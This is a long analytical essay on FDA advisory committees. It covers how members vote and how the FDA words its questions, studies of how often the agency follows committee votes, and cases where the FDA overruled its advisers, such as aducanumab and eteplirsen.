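| Few influenza B cases | No advice in the FDA's summary | Results by strain in the new trial |
| Antibody tests that may favour Moderna | No advice in the FDA's summary | New study using both egg-grown and cell-grown viruses |
| More frequent reactions | Be open with the public about them | Described on the label |
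| Unexplained deaths | Use the follow-up trial to collect more data | Separate safety study; imbalance left off the label |

The members resolved few of these concerns and mostly accepted them as reasons for more research after approval. This is defensible for a vaccine that outperformed an existing one in a large trial, but the wait for results will be long. The new trial should enrol about 800,000 people over two winters, and its final report is due in May 2030. Under the proposed design, Moderna would only have to show that flu is at most 15% more common with mFlusiva than with a high-dose vaccine.

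The missing antibody analysis arrived in time for the August decision. Higher antibody levels were associated with a lower risk of illness from both influenza A strains, but the result for influenza B was inconclusive. The committee's confidence in the antibody evidence was therefore mostly justified, although the members had voted before the FDA could share these results.

### Why members vote at the same time

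Under guidance the FDA issued in August 2008, committee members vote simultaneously, and each then states for the record how they voted and why. If they voted in turn, later voters would hear the earlier votes and might follow them against their own judgement, a pattern known as herding.

Members can herd even when they are neither timid nor careless. Suppose a drug is equally likely to deserve approval or refusal, and each of nine equally competent members has a 70% chance of judging it correctly. The first two vote yes. The third has privately concluded no, but the sensible vote is yes because two colleagues of equal ability disagree. Every later member is in the same position, so the panel votes 9 to 0 based on only two members' opinions.

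If members follow their own view whenever the evidence is evenly balanced, a panel like this will be unanimous 58% of the time when members vote in turn, but only 4% of the time when they all vote at once without conferring. Voting at once also lowers the chance of a wrong majority from about 16% to 10%. It thus makes a unanimous result much more informative.

Committee members' votes are not fully independent, because members have heard the same presentations and talked to one another before voting. A persuasive colleague can sway the others. Simultaneous voting removes only the influence of hearing other people's votes. It does not protect members from outside pressure, since the record shows how each of them voted. A member may find it harder to vote no after an hour of testimony from patients who want the drug. A secret ballot would ease that pressure, but the public could no longer check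 whether a member with a conflict of interest had voted in line with that interest.

### How the question shapes the answer

In the briefing document, FDA staff asked whether each trial was a sufficient basis for the kind of approval Moderna wanted. The voting questions were instead whether mFlusiva's benefits outweighed its risks, first in people aged 50 to 64 and then in those aged 65 and over.

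The FDA asked the committee to discuss, but not vote on, whether antibodies predict protection in the older group. A member could doubt that they do and still vote yes, because mFlusiva had beaten a standard vaccine in the main trial and seemed safe enough. The 9–0 vote therefore shows that every member thought the vaccine worth having, but some may still have doubted that the antibody data met the test for accelerated approval.

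The FDA was right to ask about the two age groups separately. A single question about everyone over 50 would have forced a member convinced only by the evidence for the younger group to endorse the vaccine for both groups or for neither. Asking whether to wait for a second season's data might have drawn out more disagreement, because a member worried about relying on one winter could have said yes without opposing the vaccine.

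The FDA writes the questions that committees vote on, and a vote means little to a reader who doesn't know the exact question. The FDA asked the peptide committee whether pharmacies should be allowed to make the products, so members could argue about access as well as evidence. It asked the sotorasib committee a narrower question, whether the trial's main result could be reliably interpreted. Most members voted no, but a member could do so and still think the drug should stay on the market.

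### What the reasons add to the count

The FDA learns from the vote count which way the committee leans, but it can also learn from the members' reasons what to do next. For example, on the day of the meeting, Raval and Brennan showed that Moderna planned only routine safety monitoring and the confirmatory trial. According to the FDA's summary, the committee acknowledged the staff's discussion of the unexplained deaths and recommended using that trial to gather more data on mortality. By August, Moderna had committed to a safety study that would compare deaths in a randomised population, with a final report due in December 2031.

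The FDA does not say that the committee's advice led to this study, and it was still negotiating the monitoring plan with Moderna when the committee met. But the commitment is close to what the members recommended, and the idea for it could not have come from the 9–0 vote alone.

Committee members' reasons are also useful when the FDA refuses a product. *FDA Advisory Committee Review of Supplemental Indications and Reasons for Non-Approval, 2008-2022* (Zhang, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) examines committee discussions of new uses that the FDA later rejected for already approved drugs. Besides the usual doubts about safety and effectiveness, the discussions covered experience with the drug in its existing use and the risk that doctors would prescribe it for unapproved uses. A sponsor can address doubts about effectiveness with another trial, but that may not settle concerns about how doctors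 will use the drug. Neither the sponsor nor the FDA could tell from the number of no votes which of these concerns members had.

The agency can also use members' reasons to decide how much weight a vote deserves. A member who supports mFlusiva because mRNA might help in a future pandemic gives the FDA little evidence about how well this vaccine would protect a 70-year-old next winter. If several members of the majority give reasons like this, the FDA has grounds to rely on the vote less than the count suggests.

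### Do temporary members vote differently?

FDA's *Draft Meeting Roster* (2026) for the mFlusiva meeting listed five standing and five temporary voting members as attending, although only nine votes were cast. The acting chair was a temporary member. In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that an even split is also normal for drug committees. Across 88 meetings on drug approvals or safety actions, counting each product as a separate meeting, temporary members filled 658 of the 1,315 places, and the typical panel had 15 voters.

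The researchers used each member's vote, taken from the transcripts, to work out what the temporary and permanent members would have recommended as separate groups. The temporary members' recommendation matched the FDA's later action at 77 meetings (88%), and the permanent members' recommendation did so at 71 (81%). This difference could be due to chance.

The FDA's action matched only the temporary members' recommendation at 12 of the 88 meetings and only the permanent members' at six. The balance between the two groups could therefore have affected the committee's advice at these 18 meetings, roughly a fifth of the total.

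Chaudhry and colleagues also reported that when members disagreed with the FDA, temporary members favored putting or keeping a drug on the market more often than permanent members did (nine of 11 disagreements against ten of 17). The article reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.25 for those figures. The article's breakdown of the permanent members' disagreements also adds up to nine, not ten. This is too little evidence to conclude that temporary members are more lenient.

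The study also cannot show that the FDA picks temporary members to get the answer it wants. It could not account for people who served at several meetings, for differences in expertise, or for members' influence on one another. A heart specialist added to a panel, for example, may know more about the disease than the regular members and vote differently for that reason. Agreement with the FDA does not prove good judgement either, since the members and the agency could both be wrong. To test whether the choice of members changes the advice, researchers would need to know whom else the FDA considered and why it chose the people it did, which the transcripts do not record.

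## How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA usually does what a majority of the committee recommends. The two main studies found rates of agreement, or concordance, of 78% and 88%. Audrey Zhang, who led the earlier study, said in BioWorld's *FDA to advisory committees we hear your opinion but* (2019) that people often quoted a figure above 90%.

### Two ways of counting

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined votes on drugs, biological products and devices from 2008 to 2015. It covered 376 of the 404 meetings that included a vote, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). Of the 376 meetings, 271 concerned new products, 78 concerned new uses of approved products, and 27 concerned safety actions such as adding a warning or withdrawing a product. Zhang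 and colleagues chose one yes-or-no question from each meeting and checked whether the FDA took the recommended action within a year. The FDA disagreed with its committee in 83 cases (22%). It was more restrictive than the committee in 62 of them and less restrictive in 21.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA's action matched the committee's vote in 262 of 298 cases (88%). They started with all 409 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2010 to 2021, then excluded meetings without a vote on a regulatory action, ties, votes replaced by a later vote and a few that did not fit their categories. They compared the remaining votes with what the FDA had done by 30 November 2022.

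| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 2008 to 2015 | 2010 to 2021 |
| Products | Drugs, biological products and devices | Products before the drug committees |
| Votes compared | 376 | 298 |
| Follow-up | One year | Until November 2022 |
| Agreement | 78% | 88% |
| Most common disagreement | FDA stricter than the committee | FDA approves after a no vote |

The figures in the last row appear to contradict each other. In the earlier study, the FDA was stricter than its committee in three quarters of the disagreements. In the later study, Daval and colleagues found 25 disagreements about new drugs, and in 20 of them the FDA had approved a drug its committee had voted down.

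### Who is stricter depends on when you look

The two studies contradict each other much less when both use the same follow-up. Daval and colleagues also checked what had happened to each new drug one year after the vote.

| Committee's vote | Approved within a year | Not approved within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 127 | 22 | 149 |
| No | 8 | 58 | 66 |
| Total | 135 | 80 | 215 |

After one year there were 30 disagreements, and the FDA was stricter in 22 of them (73%), almost the same share as in the earlier study. By November 2022, the FDA had approved 142 of the 147 drugs with a yes vote and 20 of the 60 with a no vote. (These totals are smaller because they exclude eight votes that the committees later superseded.) A longer follow-up makes the agency look more lenient because a drug that the FDA has not approved after one year may be approved within three.

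Even the one-year figures make the FDA look stricter than it was. Committees vote yes much more often than no, so the agency has more chances to be stricter than its committees than to be more lenient. According to MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), the FDA was stricter after 23% of favourable votes and more lenient after 19% of unfavourable ones. The corresponding one-year rates for new drugs in the later study are 15% and 12%.

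However, the 19% includes votes on safety actions, which account for 12 of the 21 lenient decisions. Excluding those, the FDA approved nine products or uses within a year of a no vote, or about one in ten. On approvals alone, the agency was stricter than its committees in the earlier study. The period studied may partly explain this. Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reported that almost half of the stricter decisions came in 2008 and 2009, before the later study begins.

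In 61 of the 83 disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, the FDA did not approve a product or use that the committee had supported. In another 12, it did not take a safety action that the committee had recommended. "Stricter" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the FDA's behavior, since nearly nine out of ten disagreements arose because the agency did not act within a year as the committee had wanted.

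Some of this disagreement is delay. Of the 48 new products that the FDA held back after a yes vote, 29 later won approval. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the agency can ask a sponsor for more data and wait for it, whereas a committee has to vote on what it has that day. Delay may also help explain why the two studies differ so much on safety. The FDA followed 14 of 27 safety votes in the earlier study and 23 of 26 in the later one, which allowed the agency more time to act. But the numbers are small, and the two studies covered different sets of products.

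### Late approvals after a no vote

Many of the approvals that came long after a no vote may reflect new data rather than a decision by the FDA to overrule its committee. Among the drugs that the FDA approved, the median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a yes and 700 days after a no, which is enough time for a sponsor to finish another trial. At least 12 of the 20 approvals after a no vote came more than a year after the meeting.

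The sponsor may also have asked for a narrower use. Daval and colleagues could not systematically compare the use the FDA approved with the one the committee considered, because the voting questions often did not specify a use. If a committee opposed a drug for all patients and the FDA later approved it for the sickest, they would count a disagreement, although the committee members might have welcomed the narrower approval.

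Counts of how often the FDA follows the vote can be misleading, as in the case of pembrolizumab, a cancer drug already on the market. The committee voted to defer a decision on using it for a type of breast cancer until more trial results were available. The FDA waited for the results and then approved the use. Daval and colleagues discuss this among the votes the agency did not follow, although the FDA did roughly what the members had asked.

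However, the FDA did not ask the committee members what they thought of the new results, and it usually didn't in such cases. Committees voted a second time on only eight new drugs in the whole period. They had rejected six of these at the first meeting but supported all six at the second, and the FDA then approved them. The six are a selected group, since a sponsor with weak new data would have had less reason to try again. Still, they show that members can change their minds, so an earlier no vote doesn't show what a committee would have thought of the evidence behind a later approval.

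The one-year figure is the better measure of whether the FDA follows advice, because the agency and the committee are then more likely to be judging the same evidence. The longer follow-up better shows whether a no vote keeps a drug off the market, which it often does not. Including the six drugs that went back to a committee, the FDA had approved 26 of the 66 drugs voted down (39%) by November 2022.

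### How much agreement chance would produce

For new drugs, the agreement rate after one year was 86%, but some agreement would occur even if the votes and the decisions were unrelated. Committees voted in favor of 69% of the new drugs, and the FDA approved 63% within a year. At those rates, unrelated votes and decisions would agree about 55% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that this difference could take:

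κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Daval and colleagues did not report kappa. The following is a new calculation from their one-year table:

- The committee and the FDA agreed on 127 + 58 = 185 of 215 drugs, or 86.0%.
- By chance, both would say yes to 69.3% × 62.8% = 43.5% of the drugs and both would say no to 30.7% × 37.2% = 11.4%, so they would agree on about 55%.
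- Kappa is therefore (0.860 − 0.549) / (1 − 0.549) = 0.69, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.79.

Agreement between the vote and the decision was thus about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. Someone who predicted that the FDA would approve every one of these drugs within a year would have been right 63% of the time, compared with 86% for someone who went by the committee's vote.

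The same calculation for November 2022 gives a kappa of 0.68, although the agreement rate had risen to 88%. By then the FDA had approved more of the drugs, so the agreement expected by chance had also risen, to 62%.

### Newer figures

Other counts of recent votes give similar rates. In their study of temporary members, Chaudhry and colleagues also found that the FDA followed 75 of the 88 committee recommendations (85%) within 12 months. 3D Communications, a firm that prepares sponsors for committee meetings, counted 133 meetings on drugs, biological products and devices from 2017 to 2022 (Gingery 2023, *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*). The FDA agreed with 86% of the recommendations overall and with all of them in 2022. It refused 12 products after a yes vote and approved six after a no vote. The firm counted only the FDA's first action after each meeting,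 so this count, too, makes the agency look stricter than a count with a long follow-up would.

Agreement continued into 2024. Citeline's *US FDA Calls ’Em Like Its Advisory Committees See Them* reported that, by the middle of the year, every FDA decision that year on a new drug taken to a committee had matched the vote.

According to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*, analysts at Jefferies found that the FDA went against three of seven votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. It approved two products after a no vote and refused one after a yes vote. This could be the start of a change, but seven votes are too few to show one. If the true rate of disagreement were still 16%, the FDA would go against three or more of seven votes about 9% of the time.

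The FDA followed at least two of the votes that committees took in 2026. It approved Moderna's flu vaccine seven weeks after a unanimous vote in favor. It also refused deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for heart disease caused by Duchenne muscular dystrophy, after a committee voted against it. Fidler (2026), in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*, reported that the outside experts thought Capricor had not proved a benefit. In announcing the refusal in November, the FDA accused the company of "serious data integrity violations", according to Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*. A concordance study would count this refusal as agreement, even if the FDA would have refused the product over those violations regardless of the vote.

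### Does the vote change the decision?

These figures don't prove that committees influence the FDA. Even if the agency made up its mind before every meeting and never changed it, the one-year table would look the same as long as the members read the same evidence and reached the same conclusion 86% of the time.

Daval and colleagues suggest three explanations for the high rate of agreement. The FDA may find its advisers convincing. The advisers may anticipate what the agency was going to do anyway. Or the agency may arrange the meeting in a way that favours the decision it wants.

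The last two deserve to be taken seriously. Members read the FDA staff's doubts before they vote, and those who voted no on sotorasib gave much the same reasons as the staff. They may have reached that view independently, since the trial's problems were real, but the vote alone cannot show whether they did. The FDA's control over the topic, the question and most of the seats can also favour one answer, even if the agency does not intend to manipulate the vote.

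Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a vote when the committee was divided. The agency may give more weight to a united committee, but the same pattern would appear even if the committee had no influence, because in easy cases committee members tend to agree with each other and the agency tends to agree with them.

The study found no link between members' conflicts of interest and disagreement between the FDA and its committees, but conflicts could still have affected the votes. If members with conflicts swung a vote and the FDA followed it, the case would count as agreement.

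Forrest, Lodge and colleagues reviewed the research in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (2026) and found only one study designed to estimate the influence of votes rather than count how often the FDA agreed with them. That study, Lavertu and Weimer's *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (2011), used data from 1997 to 2006 and found that a larger share of yes votes made approval more likely and quicker, after allowing for other factors such as the novelty of the product. This is better evidence of influence than a concordance rate, but a drug with strong trial results will win more votes and also impress the FDA's reviewers. Unless the researchers fully measured the strength of those results, some of the apparent effect of the vote is due to the results themselves.

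A yes-or-no comparison also misses any influence members have through the reasons they give. Zhang acknowledged to Brennan that reducing each meeting to one question loses some of the discussion, including any hesitation members expressed as they voted.

### How researchers could find out

The most direct test of the committee's influence would be for FDA reviewers to record before each meeting what they would decide and how confident they were. Researchers could then look at the cases where the committee disagreed with the reviewers. If the final decision often moved towards the vote, the committee probably had an influence. If it rarely moved, the high rate of agreement would mostly reflect shared evidence or anticipation.

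Forrest and colleagues call for studies that imitate a randomised experiment. One such study could compare products that narrowly won a vote with products that narrowly lost, since the evidence for them should be about equally strong. A large gap in approval rates would suggest that the majority itself affects the FDA's decision. But close votes are rare, and if the FDA pays attention to the members' reasons, it may treat votes of 7 to 6 and 6 to 7 as much the same advice.

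To test for anticipation and framing, researchers could give the same trial data to several mock panels. Only some would see the FDA staff's conclusions, and the wording of the question would vary. If the votes differed a great deal between panels, it would be hard to treat a real committee's agreement with the FDA as independent confirmation.

*Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, uses meeting transcripts to model how committee members learn from one another. Its results suggest that deliberation makes their recommendations considerably more accurate, which is a reason for the FDA to listen to its committees but not evidence that it does.

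The FDA's files may already contain some of the evidence needed. Outsiders can look for the reviewers' earlier opinions in the review packages for approved drugs, but they generally can't do this for refused drugs, including any that a committee persuaded the FDA not to approve.

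## Cases in which the FDA overruled its committees

In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Seven months earlier, no member of the agency's neurology committee had voted to accept Biogen's successful trial as the primary evidence that the drug worked. A congressional investigation later obtained many of the FDA's internal records, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than any other in which the agency departed from a committee's vote.

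Aducanumab and the other cases below are well known because people disputed them or researchers singled them out. These cases are too few and too selectively chosen to settle whether the FDA or its committees judge better, but they allow a closer look at what outsiders could contest, how the FDA explained its decisions and which side later evidence favoured.

### Two identical trials with different results

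Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers think amyloid drives the disease, but a long series of earlier drugs aimed at it had failed.

Biogen ran two trials with the same design, Studies 301 and 302, comparing two doses with a placebo over 18 months in people with early symptoms. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested that neither would succeed. When Biogen analysed all the data it had collected, the results conflicted. The high dose did not work in Study 301, but in Study 302, FDA (2021) reported in its decision memorandum, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo (p = 0.012) on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday function. That was a 22% smaller decline, which implies that patients worsened by about 1.8 points on placebo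 and 1.4 on the drug.

Biogen and the FDA's neurology staff looked into why Study 301 had failed. Its high-dose group happened to include more people whose disease progressed unusually fast, and many patients had received less of the drug than planned. Those who received more seemed to do about as well as similar patients in Study 302.

Tristan Massie, the FDA's statistical reviewer, replied that explanations found after the fact could not replace the planned analysis, which Study 301 had failed. Massie also suggested that the drug might have appeared to work in Study 302 because the placebo group declined faster after a change to the protocol.

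### A briefing document written with the sponsor

In June 2019 the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report on an 18-month investigation by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges over the following year. The FDA's statisticians took part at first. In September one of them told colleagues that the evidence fell short of the legal standard, and from about October the working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

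For the committee meeting, the neuroscience office chose the combined briefing document, a format that the FDA had used only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. The document lacked the separation between agency and company that the FDA later proposed for this format. FDA staff sent Biogen drafts of their responses, and on 9 October 2020 they asked the company to move one of the FDA's own paragraphs into Biogen's section. The final document included the change, so it presented the FDA's argument as Biogen's.

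The statisticians received a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after the others had begun writing. The published document still included their dissent. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported before the vote that the agency found the one positive trial persuasive, but that its statistical reviewers disagreed and wanted a new trial. Outsiders could therefore see the most important disagreement inside the FDA, but not how the document had come to favour one side.

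Public Citizen (2020) used the FDA and Biogen's joint briefing document, along with Biogen's press releases and presentations, to argue that the agency had worked too closely with the company. It asked the health department's inspector general to investigate. After the group sent a second letter, the FDA began an internal review.

The internal reviewers finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. They thought the contacts with Biogen before it applied had been appropriate, given the need for an Alzheimer's treatment. They did not think the joint document was appropriate, because FDA offices disagreed substantially about the data and the document gave their views unequal weight. They recommended using joint documents only when the agency has a unified view. A separate section for the statisticians would also have addressed the problem by letting readers compare all three positions.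 The review became public in December 2022, when the House committees released it.

### What the committee rejected

The committee met online on 6 November 2020. The FDA let members vote "uncertain" as well as yes or no.

| Question, in short | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard for Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
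| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Has Biogen presented strong evidence of an effect on the disease's underlying pathology? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| In light of all the analyses, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members objected to the wording of the voting question as well as the evidence. Oakes (2020) reported in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* that even the non-voting industry representative, Michael Gold of AbbVie, could not see how to separate two trials with identical designs. He was right to object, because a drug that does nothing has about a 2.5% chance of producing a favourable, statistically significant result in one trial, but about a 5% chance of doing so in at least one of two. The failed trial was also direct evidence about the same drug in the same kind of patient,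 and the FDA told members to ignore it when answering the question.

Massie did not get to present at the meeting, but the FDA had posted Massie's narrated slides on its website. Members repeatedly drew on that review in their questions, according to Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say*. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided". Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* reported that members also disliked how the agency had used the small early trial to support Study 302.

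Committee members do not always vote the way the FDA wants. The agency's speakers and questions favored approval, but the committee voted against it, partly because members had access to the staff's dissent.

### Approval on a different basis

Ordinary approval required Biogen to show that aducanumab helped patients, whereas accelerated approval required only that the drug remove amyloid and that this removal be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

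In the committee's third vote, which was related to the evidence on amyloid, five members thought there was strong evidence that the drug affected the disease's pathology, and nobody voted no. But the FDA never asked them whether removing amyloid was likely to help patients. At the meeting, Billy Dunn, who headed the neuroscience office, said that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy".

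The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months. According to the House committees, it turned to accelerated approval only after 7 April 2021, when an internal council of experts responded unfavourably. That council did not discuss accelerated approval either. On 26 April the director of the drug centre and the heads of the agency's biologics and cancer centres supported accelerated approval. The director of biostatistics dissented, arguing that the evidence did not justify any kind of approval. Two days later the FDA told Biogen, and on 7 June it approved the drug.

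The FDA's 2018 guidance on Alzheimer's drugs, which was still in force, stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Outside scientists had no opportunity to defend that position before the decision, because the briefing package contained the amyloid results but did not present them as grounds for approval.

This was a worse failing than departing from the vote, which the law allows. The FDA could have called the committee back, though it would probably have had to postpone its decision. It usually allows about eleven weeks to prepare a meeting, and only six remained between the 26 April briefing and the approval. If the drug worked, patients would have had to wait longer for its benefit. But the FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete the trial that was supposed to confirm that benefit, so it is hard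 to argue that the agency could not wait a few weeks for advice.

### The FDA's defence

The FDA explained its decision at length on the day it approved aducanumab. In a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*, Dunn (2021) acknowledged that members had not directly discussed accelerated approval because the meeting had focused on clinical benefit. Dunn argued that accelerated approval exists for serious diseases in which some uncertainty about the benefit remains. The drug clearly removed amyloid, and Biogen would have to test whether patients benefited.

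The agency's decision memorandum gives a fuller case for approval. Aducanumab reduced amyloid in all three trials, with larger reductions at higher doses and over longer periods. The medical reviewer and the clinical pharmacology team both recommended ordinary approval. The pharmacologists had simulated the trials and thought it practically impossible that a drug no better than placebo would produce the overall pattern of results. In their view, the agency had chosen the more cautious way to approve the drug, because it required another trial.

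The FDA later told the House committees that it had also relied on trials of two similar antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, and that not all of those data had been available in November 2020. New evidence is the best reason for an agency to depart from an earlier vote, but it is also a good reason to hold another vote. Some of this evidence was already available before the vote, since Biogen and its partner Eisai had presented results for lecanemab in 2018.

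The defence has two other weaknesses. The FDA usually relies on a substitute measure when nobody yet knows whether patients benefit, but here two large trials had measured the benefit directly, with conflicting results. Massie also found no compelling relationship between how much amyloid a patient lost and how fast that patient declined. Such a relationship can be hard to detect in individuals, but the new case for approval depended on it.

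Patients also took on a risk for this uncertain benefit. Brain scans showed swelling or bleeding in 41% of those on the high dose, against 10% on placebo. About a quarter of the affected patients on the high dose had symptoms, usually headaches. The FDA concluded that doctors could manage the problem with scans and careful observation.

### Resignations, inquiries and the end of sales

Three committee members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". He later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues that counted how often the FDA follows its committees' advice.

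The FDA approved aducanumab for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only in people at an early stage. The agency narrowed the label a month later, at Biogen's request. Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'* covered the FDA's internal reviews, released after the approval, which set out the statisticians' objections in full.

Few patients received the drug. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and soon cut that to $28,200, but several large hospitals refused to use it and sales in 2021 were only $3 million. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would give up the drug, and it ended the confirmatory trial before it could show whether aducanumab slows the disease.

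Trials of other amyloid drugs give only indirect evidence about whether the FDA was right to approve aducanumab. In September 2022 Biogen and Eisai announced that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people. Two months later Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. The lecanemab result partly supports the FDA's decision, because it suggests that removing amyloid can help. But the committee had voted on the evidence for aducanumab, not on the amyloid theory, and nothing since has shown that it misread that evidence.

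The health department's inspector general also examined 24 accelerated approvals in *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) and had concerns about three: aducanumab, eteplirsen and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved all three drugs despite concerns from its own reviewers or an advisory committee, and in two cases it used analyses that were not in the sponsor's original plan. Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program* summarised the inspector general's conclusion as that aducanumab was generally an outlier. For the other 21 drugs, the inspector general found that the agency had used the process consistently and that any committee it consulted had supported approval.

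### Eteplirsen

Eteplirsen (Exondys 51) is Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles because they lack the protein dystrophin. In 2016 the same neurology committee narrowly advised against it. The main trial was very small, and the drug raised dystrophin only slightly. Many of the FDA's reviewers agreed with the committee.

Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, disagreed and decided to grant accelerated approval. A senior reviewer appealed to the FDA Commissioner, Robert Califf, who let Woodcock's decision stand. The agency published the memoranda from this dispute with the approval, so doctors could read the opposing officials' own case against the drug. Unlike the aducanumab committee, this committee had also voted on the evidence for accelerated approval, and outsiders had been able to contest that evidence beforehand.

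In this respect the FDA handled eteplirsen better, but its decision depended on a later trial to confirm the benefit. Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025) notes that the inspector general found this trial had been delayed. More than eight years after the approval, patients were still taking the drug, and neither the committee nor Woodcock had been proved right.

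### Other approvals against advice

Daval and colleagues describe two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, that the FDA approved even though committee members had voted to delay a decision until further trial results arrived. The trial that members had wanted to see for selinexor, a treatment for multiple myeloma, later met its main goal, so some patients got a useful drug sooner because the FDA did not wait. That does not make the advice bad, since nobody knew the result when the committee voted.

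According to BioSpace, the FDA approved two products against its committees' advice in 2025: Zusduri, UroGen's treatment for bladder cancer, and Blenrep, GSK's treatment for multiple myeloma. ODAC voted five to four against Zusduri. The main trial had no comparison group, so members could not easily tell how much longer the drug kept tumours away than surgery would have. A one-vote majority gives an agency little reason to defer, particularly if its own staff can judge the evidence just as well.

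The FDA may also have had reason to doubt that the panel had the right expertise. An anonymous agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the agency from recruiting temporary members with that expertise for ODAC's May 2025 session, at which the committee considered four applications, including Zusduri. If this single account is accurate, the FDA itself had weakened the advice it then set aside.

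GSK asked the FDA to approve Blenrep in two drug combinations. Committee members worried about damage to patients' eyes and about whether GSK had found the right dose, and they voted 5 to 3 against one combination and 7 to 1 against the other. The FDA approved only the combination with the closer vote, and only for patients who had already tried more treatments than GSK had proposed to require. Jefferies correctly counted this as a departure from the vote, but the agency had moved some way towards the committee's view.

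### Votes in favour that the FDA did not follow

The FDA can also reject a drug that its committee supports. In 2018, committee members voted 12 to 8 in favor of volanesorsen, a drug for a rare inherited disorder that causes very high levels of fat in the blood. The drug lowered those levels, but it could also cause a dangerous fall in platelets, the blood cells that stop bleeding. The FDA rejected it, and Daval and colleagues found no later approval.

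The FDA's refusal to approve volanesorsen was hardly a surprise, since outsiders could see both the benefit and the danger in the briefing package and eight of the 20 advisers had voted no. The FDA did not publish its complete response letters at the time, so the public could read the advisers' reasons for their votes but had to rely on the company for the agency's reasons. European regulators conditionally approved the drug in 2019 on much the same evidence. The different decisions probably had more to do with how much risk each agency would accept than with the facts.

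The refusal in 2025 of Seikagaku's SI-6603, the slipped-disc injection for which one member had needed a waiver, also followed a favourable vote.

The FDA had already granted Roche's cancer drug atezolizumab (Tecentriq) accelerated approval for several uses when it asked the committee whether two of them, one in breast cancer and one in bladder cancer, should remain. The committee voted to keep both, but the FDA asked Roche to withdraw both uses, and Roche did. Roche said that, for breast cancer, the FDA had pointed to changes in the available treatments. If so, the FDA may have been answering a different question from the committee's, because a drug with uncertain benefits is harder to justify once patients have a better alternative.

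The FDA overruled its committees in only two of eight votes on withdrawing accelerated approvals and followed them in the other six. The committees had favored withdrawal in four of the eight votes and opposed it in four. Two disagreements are too few to show that the FDA is generally tougher than its committees on drugs whose benefits remain unconfirmed.

Daval and colleagues found three cases in which the FDA did less about safety than committee members wanted. It declined to advise doctors never to use certain steroid injections near the spine for pain, to change the dosing instructions for the painkiller acetaminophen, or to stop over-the-counter sales of two asthma medicines for use in nebulisers. The FDA can therefore look stricter or more lenient than its committees depending on whether the vote was about a new drug or one already in use.

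### The Duchenne and melanoma votes of July 2026

On 29 and 30 July 2026 the FDA's committee on cell and gene therapies reviewed two products that the agency had refused. RAPS reported that members voted 9 to 3 against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and 10 to 3 in favour of RP1, Replimune's treatment for advanced melanoma. The FDA had refused RP1 twice and was due to decide again by 2 August. RAPS published its report two days before that deadline, so the report does not show whether the agency followed the vote. Reviewers had very little time to use the members' reasons, because the deadline came three days after the vote.

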